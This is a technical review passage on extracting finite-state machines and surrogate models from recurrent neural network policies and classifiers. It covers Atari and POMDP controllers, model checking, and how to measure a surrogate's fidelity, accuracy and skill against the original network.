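Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn a trained recurrent policy into a Moore machine whose outputs are actions. They use autoencoders, which are networks that compress a vector into a short code and then rebuild the vector from the code. Each unit of the code must be −1, 0 or 1. The method has six steps:

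1. Run the policy and record its hidden states, along with the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that memory and observations pass through the codes. The result is called a Moore machine network.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune this network until its action probabilities match those of the original policy.
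5. Run it again and tabulate the transitions. Each distinct memory code becomes a state.
6. Minimise the machine, and also merge any observation codes that always have the same effect.

Rounding is an obstacle to gradient descent, because a small change in a unit's value usually leaves the rounded value the same. Koul and colleagues calculate the gradients as if the rounding weren't there. They also replace the usual tanh function, which is so steep at zero that units seldom settle there, with

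φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

The slope of φ at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so small inputs produce outputs close to zero. For an input of 0.3, φ gives 0.08, while tanh gives 0.29.

The conveyor network of Brusaferri and colleagues still passed the full hidden vector from step to step. Here only the code is passed on, so the same pair of state and observation codes always leads to the same next state. Koul and colleagues couldn't train good networks of this kind from scratch on Atari video games, but found it much easier to insert the codes into a policy that already played well.

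The first tests of the method used artificial tasks with known solutions. In one task, the best action depended only on the current observation. In another, the observations were useless and the agent had to count steps. A third required both using the current observation and counting steps. Eleven of the 12 extracted machines were the smallest correct ones, and the other had 50 states instead of 10. On the Tomita grammars, a 16-unit code gave the correct machine for every grammar except the sixth. With an 8-unit code, the machine for the fifth grammar had 115 states instead of 4.

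For six Atari games, nobody knew what the machines should look like. These results are for a memory code of 64 units and an observation code of 100:

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after | Observation codes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
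| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

A code of 64 units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the Pong policy used only 380 of them. With a larger observation code, the minimised Pong machine had 3 states and 10 observation codes.

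The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare moments that the autoencoders reproduced badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The discrete network never presses it, so the game times out.

Koul and colleagues used the machines to find out how the policies use memory. In the Pong machine, the observation code alone determines the next state, so they concluded that the policy needs no memory. The Freeway policy always goes up. The Bowling machine has only one observation code, so its actions don't depend on the screen. It plays a fixed opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching the game. Koul and colleagues didn't try to interpret the individual states.

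### Keeping the decision points

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found minimised machines a poor starting point for understanding a policy. Minimisation preserves the machine's actions but can merge states with different meanings, so screens that look quite different to a person can lead to the same state. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state of the minimised machine covers having a ghost close behind the player, having no ghost nearby, and the beginning and end of the game.

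Gaps in the transition table probably make this worse. Most pairs of state and observation never occur in the recorded runs, and the minimisation algorithm, which Paull and Unger published in 1959, can merge two states as long as their known transitions don't clash. Take an invented run with four states:

- state 1 (left) goes to state 2 on observation b;
- state 2 (left) goes to state 3 on observation c;
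- state 3 (right) goes to state 4 (left) on observation d.

The algorithm can merge all three "left" states. The merged state transitions to itself on b and to "right" on c, so the machine's action appears to depend on the observation. In the recorded run, however, each state had only one possible successor.

Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and simplify only its diagram. They replace any sequence of states without a choice with a single arrow, unroll loops that involve no choice about when to leave, and combine parallel arrows between the same two states. They also collapse the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

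To find out what a decision depends on, they take two observations that lead to different branches and divide the difference between their codes among the pixels. For a code unit whose value before rounding is f, the pixels' shares S_i satisfy

Σ_i S_i(o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) − f(o_2)

In Pong, the simplified machine had one decision point, at the start of each round, where it entered one of three loops. The observations that led to different loops were almost identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and this difference determined which loop the machine entered.

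Danesh and colleagues then tested whether such choices matter. They remove branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and send the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score holds up, the branch stays out. The table shows the results for some of the tasks:

| Task | States in full machine | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Decision points after minimising | Score: full, pruned, minimised |
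|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 21, 21, 21 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 3,060, 3,080, 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 1,820, 1,820, 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 500, 500, 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | −77.1, −80.7, −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 | 204.9, 197.3, 147 |

Minimisation added 19 decision points to the Boxing machine, which previously had none. Danesh and colleagues could prune all seven Atari policies they studied to a fixed sequence of actions without lowering their scores. They found the same with policies trained by R2D2, a newer algorithm whose policies scored higher in four of the seven games.

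These versions of the games were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same game and a fixed sequence of actions could always work. Danesh and colleagues accept this, but point out that the networks had instead learned to branch on details that made no difference to the score. A person who saw only that the Pong network attends to the ball would assume it was following the ball's movement.

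For Pong, the minimised machine in one paper suggests a policy that needs only the current screen, while the pruned machine in the other needs only its memory. Both can be correct, because in a deterministic game each screen appears at a predictable time, so either the screen or the step count is enough to choose the action. Neither machine shows which one the network uses. Pruning can also change the actions while keeping the score, as Danesh and colleagues acknowledge, so a pruned machine may describe the network less accurately than the full one.

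The method gave clearer explanations for two control tasks that involve randomness, such as random starting positions. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the machine switches between moving left and moving right mainly according to how fast the pole is falling. In Acrobot, the agent must swing up a two-part arm. One state pushes the arm until it can rise no further, and the other adds force as the arm swings back.

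Lunar Lander still had 230 decision points after pruning, which made it too complicated for this kind of summary. On Atari games with added randomness, different runs passed through mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the quantisation may be inadequate, or that the policies actually store many separate sequences and follow whichever best fits the current observation.

### Checking and repairing a controller

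A program called a model checker can check a finite-state controller combined with a model of its environment. Carr and colleagues use model checking to improve the controller as well as test it. They insert a quantised bottleneck into a recurrent policy, extract a controller and calculate whether it meets a requirement such as "reach the target with a probability of at least 0.9".

If the controller fails, they find the situations responsible and measure the entropy of its action choices there. High entropy means the choices are close to random, so they retrain the network on examples from those situations. Low entropy suggests that the controller chooses consistently but can't distinguish some situations, so they allow it more states. The one-state controller that always goes up has an entropy of 0, and adding a second state solves the problem.

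On a 25 × 25 grid, the extracted 16-state controller reached the goal at an average cost of 35.32, while a 24-state controller with a hand-designed memory had a cost of 531.05. But retraining changes the network, so the final controller doesn't explain the original policy.

### Lexpop

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to much larger problems. Its system, Lexpop, needs a complete model of the environment. Lexpop trains an LSTM policy in a simulation of that model, extracts a controller, and calculates the controller's exact value, which is either its expected reward or its probability of reaching a goal. The paper compares two extraction methods, which both use a record of about a million steps containing observations and actions but no hidden states.

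#### Merging recorded runs

The first method, Alergia, arranges the recorded runs in a prefix tree, as Merrill and Tsilivis did with strings. They merged states with similar hidden vectors, whereas Alergia merges states if the policy's later behaviour is similar. It uses a χ² (chi-squared) test to decide whether two sets of action counts could plausibly come from the same probabilities.

Suppose the policy went left 60 times out of 100 after one history and 50 times out of 100 after another. The test statistic is 2.0, below the usual threshold of 3.84, so Alergia can merge the states reached by the two histories if their later behaviour also matches. With 600 and 500 times out of 1,000 each, the statistic is 20.2 and the states stay separate. More data can therefore lead to a larger controller. If the policy is equivalent to a finite-state controller, Alergia finds that controller in the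 limit of infinite data.

#### A surrogate network with a few memory states

The other method trains a second network to predict the recorded actions, but allows it only a fixed number of memory states. At each step, this surrogate gives every possible next state a score. The scores form a vector p, and training uses the Gumbel-softmax technique to choose among them:

y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

Here g is random noise and τ is the temperature. As in state-regularised networks, a lower temperature pushes the weights towards a single state. Training starts with a softer choice of state, which gradient descent can adjust, and gradually lowers the temperature.

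To extract the controller, Hudák and colleagues set the memory to each state in turn, feed in every possible observation, and record the probabilities of each action and next state. They then remove any states that the controller can't reach. Their design never produces more than the chosen number of states, whereas a code of B three-valued units can produce up to 3^B. It also allows random transitions, unlike the quantised bottleneck.

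#### Exact evaluation

With a controller in place, the environment becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves between situations with fixed probabilities. Its value starting from situation s and controller state n is

V(s, n) = R(s, n) + Σ T(s′, n′ | s, n) V(s′, n′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to each next pair, and the sum covers all such pairs. Suppose that from one pair, each step reaches the goal with probability 0.5, fails permanently with probability 0.1, and stays at the same pair with probability 0.4. The probability of eventual success satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.4V, so V is about 0.83. The model checker Storm solves such equations for every pair at once, which covers runs of any length. For the LSTM, Hudák and colleagues could only estimate the value from simulations of up to about 600 steps.

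The table shows results for seven problems, and higher values are better. SAYNT is an existing planner that works directly from the model. The Lexpop figures are averages of the middle half of ten training runs.

| Problem | Situations | SAYNT | LSTM (estimated) | Alergia controller (states) | Gumbel-softmax controller (3 states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
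| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The controllers lost little of the LSTM's value, and on the five largest problems they clearly beat the planner. On rocks-16 the planner did better than both Lexpop and its LSTM.

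Hudák and colleagues set the limit of three states in advance. They also made the surrogate network larger than the LSTM and trained it to avoid relying on memory where the current observation was enough. A controller with a small memory can still be hard to read. The evade problem has about 158,000 observations, so a three-state controller needs a table of about 474,000 rows, though decision trees like those of Azeem and colleagues might shorten it.

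#### Families of environments

Hudák and colleagues also looked for a single controller that works across a family of environments, such as a grid with obstacles in thousands of possible arrangements. They score each controller by its value in the environment where it performs worst. Lexpop finds that environment, adds it to the training set, trains the policy further and extracts a new controller. Adding randomly chosen environments instead made training unstable and gave worse controllers.

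On a drone problem with 3,200 variants, both extraction methods reached a worst-case value of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method called RFPG. With moving obstacles, the Gumbel-softmax controllers averaged −87, the Alergia controllers −159 and RFPG −2,114. RFPG did better on two of the smaller problems.

The gap between the network and the controller was larger here than on single environments. Part of the gap arises because the comparison sets the network's average on its training environments against the controller's worst case in the whole family. Hudák and colleagues therefore compared the two on the same environments for an obstacle-avoidance problem with 7,056 variants. A gap remained, and it grew as the network improved.

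To find the cause of the performance gap, they replaced the surrogate's few discrete states with an ordinary GRU memory. This version performed as well as the original network, so they attribute the gap to the limited memory and not to the training. Because the GRU removes the limit completely, the experiment doesn't show how many states would have been enough.

### Equal reward and equal actions

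Lexpop's results compare values, and two policies can have the same value without choosing the same actions. If two routes to a shop are equally long, a surrogate that always takes the left one has the same value as a network that always takes the right one, but it predicts every turn incorrectly. Conversely, the discrete Breakout network could match the original's actions at almost every step and still lose nearly half the points by failing to press one button.

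*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) reports that, in simulated driving, the largest decision trees matched the original policies on over 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Small differences in action add up because each one changes the situations the agent meets next. Agreement therefore also depends on whether it is measured in situations the network reaches or those the surrogate reaches.

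Bewley argues that researchers should decide whether they want to replace an agent or interpret it. Reward is the right measure for a replacement, and a controller that corrects the network's mistakes is then an improvement, but in an interpretation the same correction hides a weakness in the network. Carr et al. and Hudák et al. want good controllers, so their measure suits their aim. Koul et al. and Danesh et al. want to understand the network, but their main evidence for the Atari machines is also the score, although Koul et al. do at least fine-tune on the network's action probabilities.

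Some extraction methods are designed to favour reward. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) analyse a method that gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would reduce the reward more. They report that its explanations had a success rate of only about 40% on one task in the video game StarCraft II. Their alternative subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the surrogate's action probabilities differ from the agent's. *ORCAID* (2026) reports the ratio of rewards and the error in the actions separately, so readers can judge both how well a surrogate performs and how closely it matches the agent.

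### What a proof about the controller covers

Storm's value of 0.58 for the drone controller is exact, but it applies only to that controller in that model of the environment. The LSTM's 0.61 is still an estimate, and the LSTM may fail in situations that the controller handles correctly. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, similarly note that explanations describe the approximation, not the original policy.

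A guarantee about the controller can carry over to the network if the two rarely disagree. Suppose both are deterministic and a researcher runs the controller while the network reads the same observations. Both would produce the same run until their first disagreement. If they disagree in at most 1% of runs, their probabilities of reaching the goal can differ by at most 0.01. By the formula for random testing, 300 independent runs without disagreement would establish that 1% limit with 95% confidence. The test is demanding because one different action makes the whole run count as a disagreement, even if it has no effect on the reward.

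Researchers can also try to verify the recurrent policy directly. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) does this for agents with memory that interact with an uncertain environment, including agents whose networks use ReLU units. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exact worst-case verification takes too much computation for recurrent policies, and methods that enclose the hidden states in intervals include histories that could never occur. The paper's method learns which histories are feasible and estimates from samples how often the policy misbehaves. This estimate is weaker than a proof, but it applies to the network itself rather than to an extracted state machine.

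## Measuring how well the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs

Nobody has a true automaton for hospital records or office sensors, so the main evidence for a surrogate on such data is how often its outputs match the network's. Kazhdan and colleagues tested their state machines this way, once with decision trees as transition rules and once with small neural networks. The original networks had accuracies of 96.1 ± 0.1% on room occupancy and 85.5 ± 1.1% on hospital mortality. The surrogates scored as follows:

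| | Room, trees | Room, neural-network rules | Hospital, trees | Hospital, neural-network rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8 ± 0.3% | 96.0 ± 0.3% | 79.7 ± 1.6% | 82.3 ± 0.9% |
| Fidelity | 95.9 ± 0.3% | 97.1 ± 0.3% | 87.5 ± 1.0% | 91.7 ± 0.8% |
| Precision | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.01 |
| Recall | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.01 |
| F1 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.01 |

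Precision is the share of the surrogate's positive outputs ("occupied" or "sick") that match the network's. Recall is the share of the network's positive outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and F1 combines the two.

Most of the hospital trees' errors come from labeling patients "healthy" when the network predicts death. Their recall is 0.81, so they miss about one in five of the deaths the network predicts. A machine with the same three states but neural-network rules reaches a recall of 0.93, so much of the loss comes from the trees rather than the clustering.

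### Fidelity and accuracy

Measuring the surrogate's accuracy requires true labels, which for the room data come from photographs taken every minute, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Occupancy Detection* (2016). Fidelity compares the surrogate's outputs with the network's, so a researcher could measure it in any building with the same sensors, without a camera.

When there are only two possible outputs, exactly one of the two models is right in every disagreement. Let x be the share of cases in which only the network is right, and y the share in which only the surrogate is right. Then

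x + y = 1 − fidelity

x − y = network's accuracy − surrogate's accuracy

If all the hospital figures come from the same patients, the network and the trees disagree on 12.5% of them, and the network's accuracy is 5.8 percentage points higher. This means that only the network is right for about 9.2% of patients and only the trees are right for about 3.3%, so the network is right in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements. For room occupancy, only the network is right in 2.2% of cases and only the trees are right in 1.9%. The two accuracies are therefore almost equal, even though the outputs differ in 4.1% of cases.

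Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence of similar behaviour. *PINE* (2026) makes the same point about tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Common methods for removing some of the trees kept test accuracy close to the original but changed individual predictions.

### One-step and free-running evaluation

A researcher can test a state machine in two ways. In one-step evaluation, the network's hidden vector supplies the true previous machine state at every step, and the transition rule predicts only the next state. In free-running evaluation, the machine starts in c_0 and uses its own previous state after that, so one wrong transition can affect everything after it.

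Suppose the transition rules agree with the network on 99% of single steps, and a machine that has gone wrong never gets back in step. The probability that it is still in step after 48 steps is

0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.62

In 38% of runs, the machine is in the wrong state by the end.

Now suppose that a machine in the wrong state returns to the right one with probability r at each step. If ε is the one-step error rate and p_t is the probability of being out of step after t steps, then

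p_t = (1 − r) p_{t−1} + ε (1 − p_{t−1})

The probability of being out of step settles at ε / (ε + r). For ε = 0.01 and r = 0.2, it is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 5%. The table shows this probability for three values of r.

| Steps | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 24 | 21.4% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| 48 | 38.3% | 15.8% | 4.8% |

Surrogates with the same one-step score can thus produce very different results, because recovery from a wrong state depends on the task. In the invented light-sensor machine from the first section, a wrong state lasts only while the light stays between 200 and 400 lux, because any reading outside that range determines the next state by itself. No input does this in the parity task, so a machine with the wrong count stays wrong until it makes a second mistake.

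The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely at every step. In practice, a machine whose state differs from the network's applies its rules to unfamiliar inputs. The tree for "occupied" was trained only on readings that arrived while the network was in that state. If the machine is in "occupied" by mistake, the tree receives readings from an empty room, and one-step evaluation never tests it on those.

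One-step scores can also be high simply because the state rarely changes. In the earlier example of an eight-hour working day, a rule that never leaves "occupied" was right on 99.8% of steps, which is higher than a one-step agreement of 99%. A free run would make the rule's fault obvious, because it would stay in "occupied" indefinitely.

#### Checking the states before the transitions

If a state mixes hidden vectors for which the network gives different answers, even perfect transitions can't give the right output for all of them. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) measures this mixing with a score called purity, which is the share of sequences for which the network's answer matches the most common answer in the cluster containing the sequence's final hidden vector. The network itself computes each hidden vector, so purity tests the states but not the transition rules.

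K-means gave a purity between 93% and 98%, with 15 to 100 clusters, on networks with 64 recurrent units that recognised handwritten digits or one-second recordings of eight spoken commands. At 93%, a machine with faultless transitions would still give a different answer from the network on 7% of sequences. A purity score means little without the number of states. An older grid-based method reached 99% on one of the speech networks, but it needed 187,660 states, and those that contained any final vectors had only 1.4 each on average.

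If purity is 97% and free-running fidelity is 88%, most of the loss must come from the transitions. One-step evaluation can then show whether the transition rules are poor or small errors are building up.

#### What the hospital score measures

In the pseudocode of Kazhdan and colleagues, the machine carries its own concept from step to step, so their fidelity figures come from free-running evaluation. They don't report one-step agreement. For hospital mortality, the machine's last output is its prediction, so the test doesn't check the steps that led to it.

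Very different machines can have a fidelity of 87.5% after 48 hourly steps. If a wrong state always gives a wrong output and the machine never recovers from one, the one-step agreement must be 99.7%. If the machine recovers with probability 0.2 at each step, about 97% is enough. Someone who wants to explain a prediction by the path "healthy, uncertain, sick" therefore needs to measure how often the network's own hidden vectors follow that path, because the final output doesn't show it.

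### Constant answers and class balance

If a network outputs "empty" for 90% of inputs, a surrogate that always outputs "empty" has a fidelity of 90%. A surrogate with a fidelity of 92% would sound good, but its output would differ from the network's on 8% of inputs, only a fifth fewer than the constant surrogate's 10%.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, turns this comparison into a score:

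skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(reference)

D is the average squared difference from the network's output. For outputs of 0 and 1, D is the share of disagreements. The reference is any simpler predictor that the researcher chooses and names. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the surrogate is worse than the reference. In the example above, the skill is 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2.

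Kazhdan and colleagues don't report a constant answer, but their figures are enough to estimate one. If π is the share of cases in which the network's output is positive, F the fidelity, P the precision and R the recall, then

1 − F = π [(1 − R) + R (1 − P) / P]

The first term in the brackets counts the positives that the surrogate misses, and the second counts its false alarms. For the hospital trees, π is about 0.56. Always answering "sick" would give a fidelity of 56%, so the trees' 87.5% corresponds to a skill of about 0.72. For room occupancy, π is between 0.34 and 0.39, depending on which surrogate's figures are used. Always answering "empty" would give a fidelity of 61% to 66%, and both surrogates have a skill of about 0.9.

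The hospital estimate is close to one half because the data were balanced. On a real ward the network would predict death much less often. Suppose it did so for 10% of patients, while the trees caught the same share of these and raised false alarms at the same rate as before:

| | Balanced test data | Network predicts death for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of a constant answer | 56% | 90% |
| Fidelity of the trees | 87.5% | 94% |
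| Precision | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Skill over the constant answer | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Fidelity rises although the surrogate hasn't changed. At the same time, almost a third of its "sick" outputs would now contradict the network.

Accurate models also agree with each other on most cases, even if neither was trained to imitate the other, because two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The room-occupancy network is wrong on 3.9% of cases, so any model that is wrong on 4% of the same cases must agree with it on at least 92.1%. This makes the trees' 95.9% fidelity less impressive. On the hospital task, a model with 80% accuracy is guaranteed a fidelity of only 65.5%, so high fidelity there would be stronger evidence that the surrogate had learned from the network.

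### Whether the memory helps

Kazhdan and colleagues don't report the most important baseline, a decision tree without memory. This tree would be trained to predict the network's output from the current reading alone, with about as many tests as the whole state machine has. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of the 95.9% comes from the named states and the transitions between them.

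A memoryless tree could do very well on the room data, because the light and carbon dioxide readings from a single minute predict occupancy about as accurately as the LSTM does. Kazhdan and colleagues also suggest that the current reading is enough for this task. If a memoryless tree matched the network 95% of the time, the state machine's skill over it would be only 1 − 0.041/0.05 = 0.18. If the tree matched the network 80% of the time, the skill would be 0.80 and the case for the state machine would be strong.

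The baseline also matters for the hospital task, but the comparison would be harder to design. The network receives 48 hours of data, so a decision tree given only the last hour would have less information than the state machine. A fairer baseline might be a tree that also receives simple summaries, such as the lowest blood pressure so far. If that tree did as well as the state machine, the order of events would add little to the explanation.

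### Which cases and which moments count

The hospital scores also cover only patients about whom the network was confident, because Kazhdan and colleagues wanted to capture its typical behaviour and left other cases for later work. But a surrogate and a network probably disagree most on borderline patients. If 30% of patients were borderline and the trees matched the network on 60% of them, overall fidelity would be 0.7 × 87.5% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 79%.

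Limiting a claim to confident cases is acceptable as long as the limit is clear. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a method for shrinking tree ensembles that guarantees unchanged predictions only for typical inputs on which the original ensemble is confident. If a hospital's surrogate had a fidelity score that covered only cases where the network was confident, a doctor would have to run the network first to find out whether the score applied to a patient.

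Average fidelity can also be high even when fidelity is poor in the cases that matter most. Burger shows this with a small neural network that separates two groups of points on a plane. For each of 50 points near the boundary between the groups, he fitted a simple surrogate to the network's probabilities in the surrounding area. The surrogates had an average skill of 0.74 over the whole area but only 0.26 close to the points they were meant to explain. The overall score was higher because only 4.3% of the test points lay that close.

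For a state machine, the critical steps are those where the network changes its answer. If this happens twice in an hour of room data, a surrogate that gets one of those two steps wrong and 97.5% of the others right has an overall fidelity of about 96%. That is roughly the published figure for the trees, so they could be missing half of all arrivals and departures. Scoring these steps separately would show whether they are, perhaps with an allowance for a change that comes a minute early or late.

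A one-step delay may have affected the published scores. If the experiments followed the paper's pseudocode and not its main text, every output came one step late, which would cause one disagreement each time the output changed. With two changes an hour, that would be 3.3% of outputs, most of the 4.1% on which the trees and the network differ. For hospital patients, the delay would mean that the last hour of readings had no effect on the answer.

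Kazhdan and colleagues also cut the room data into short sequences, each with 60 readings, so both models restart every hour and no error can last longer than that. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 20,560 readings in three files, which makes about 340 sequences across training, validation and testing. Because readings a minute apart are usually almost the same, the number of sequences is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of readings.

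### Later results on continuous inputs

No one appears to have independently replicated either case study. The closest later result is in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, which extracts automata from Elman networks that read real numbers. It adapts the seven Tomita grammars by replacing one symbol with any number from 0 to 10 and the other with any negative number down to −10. For example, the rule against three 0s in a row becomes a rule against three negative numbers in a row.

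The method merges the states of a prefix tree, as Merrill and Tsilivis did, but labels each transition with an interval of numbers. It reached 100% fidelity on all seven languages with one to four states. The paper separately reports zero false acceptances, which can arise when an interval is too broad, and zero false rejections, which can arise when too few runs are recorded. These figures replace those in an earlier version of the paper, whose code had errors in merging, minimisation and network training.

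This shows that extraction can work even when there are infinitely many possible inputs. But the languages depend only on whether each number is negative, and the researcher has to divide the number line before extraction starts. Dividing it at zero almost reduces the problem to the original one with two symbols. If the division is too coarse, the network can give different outputs for two sequences that the automaton can't distinguish. The method can detect this in the recorded runs, and the researcher then has to try a finer division. Nobody knows the right thresholds for blood pressure or heart rate in advance, and the paper leaves real-world time series to future work.

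### Inputs unlike the training data

A good score on held-out sequences shows only that the surrogate matches the network on similar inputs. The simplest way to make the test harder is to use longer sequences. For example, a room-occupancy surrogate could run for a whole day, or 1,440 one-minute steps, without a restart. If it recovers from errors, its fidelity should level off after the first few minutes; otherwise, fidelity will keep falling. The network itself may become unreliable on sequences much longer than those it trained on, but a faithful surrogate should fail in the same way.

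#### Hidden vectors that fit no state

Unfamiliar inputs can take the network to parts of its hidden space that it never entered during training. k-means still assigns each of these vectors to the nearest cluster, however far away it is, and the surrogate does not flag it. Golshanrad and Faghih add a distance limit, r, for clusters at the edge of the occupied space. They measure the distance from the cluster's centre to its border with each neighbouring cluster and set r to the largest of these distances. If the borders are 1.2 and 2.0 away, r is 2.0, so a vector assigned to this cluster but 2.5 from its centre becomes a new state.

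They then tried to predict when the network itself would be wrong. For each input, they counted new states and new transitions, and calculated how common the observed transitions had been in training. They also counted the training sequences that had ended in the same state with the same answer, and calculated their share of all sequences ending in that state. A tree-based model trained on these six features had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. With states from the grid-based method, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.87.

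Most of this success came from the share of training sequences with the same answer, which had an importance of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.05 for new transitions and 0.01 for new states. Ending in a known state whose training sequences had different answers was therefore a much better warning sign than leaving the known states altogether. New states might matter more for inputs stranger than those tested, which were rotated or resized digits and recordings with noise or altered speed and pitch.

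These features predict the network's errors, which are different from disagreements between the network and a surrogate. A researcher could train the same kind of model to predict disagreements instead. That model would need the network's hidden vectors for each new case, so it could check the surrogate only while the network was also running.

#### Impossible inputs

Researchers often create unusual inputs by adding random noise to real ones, but many of these inputs may be impossible. Burger added noise to five numerical features from census records, and about 73% of the new records broke a physical constraint. Most had a negative capital gain or loss. If both values start at zero, noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of records. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Drawing from similar real records broke no constraints.

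Light readings at night have the same problem, since they are close to zero and noise would make many of them negative. If the surrogate and the network disagree on a negative light reading, we learn little about how well the surrogate explains the network. Real sequences from another season or another office would make a better test.

#### Searching for disagreements

Random tests rarely find uncommon errors, so the query-based methods search for counterexamples. Vidal and Ferry describe how such a search can guarantee that a reduced tree ensemble agrees with the original on every input. An optimisation program looks for any input on which the two disagree, adds it to the list of cases that the reduced ensemble must get right, and repeats this until no such input exists. Even for tree models, the problem is hard in the worst case, since deciding whether a single decision tree is equivalent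 to an ensemble is NP-hard.

Agreement on every possible input may also be unnecessary. *PINE* limits the search to a region that contains a chosen share of real data, so it can remove more trees. For a hospital surrogate, a similar limit would keep the search away from impossible patients. Any counterexamples found should be reported alongside the fidelity score but not counted in it, because a deliberate search doesn't measure how often the two models disagree in ordinary use.

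### A close match that misses what made the network accurate

High fidelity can also mislead someone who wants to understand why a network performs well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For comparison, he trained another linear model directly on the true costs.

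He scored them with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the results were:

| Model | R² on true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced most of the variation in the network's predictions but none of what made the network better than a simple model. It did worse than the linear model trained without the network. Someone who wanted to learn what drives insurance costs would have done better to read the weights of that linear model than those of the surrogate.

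In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest 10%. In the middle group, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's, but in the richest group it was 0.086 smaller. The network was much less accurate in the richest group, but the surrogate's fidelity to it hardly changed, so measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed that the surrogate was the more accurate model there.

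Both experiments used linear surrogates and single cases instead of sequences, and an R² of 0.65 is not a close match. The insurance result also comes from one small data set. But the reasoning also applies to state machines. The hospital trees match the network on 87.5% of patients and lose 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. They may lose it on patients for whom the network uses a pattern that the trees can't express. Training a three-state machine directly on the patients' outcomes would show whether any three-state machine must lose this much accuracy, or whether imitating the network increased the loss.

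### What a report on a surrogate should contain

Burger recommends deciding first which inputs the explanation is for, and then reporting separate measurements, since the right way to combine them depends on the use. For a state machine extracted from a recurrent network, the following would let a reader judge its outputs:

- **The test data:** the number and length of the sequences, how the researcher balanced or filtered them, and what share of cases each filter removed.
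- **Accuracy:** the scores of the network, the surrogate, and a model of the surrogate's type trained on the true answers, all on the same cases.
- **Free-running fidelity:** the number of cases for each combination of network output and surrogate output, so that readers can work out precision, recall and the effect of a different class balance. The spread should come from whole sequences and repeated extractions, not from single steps.
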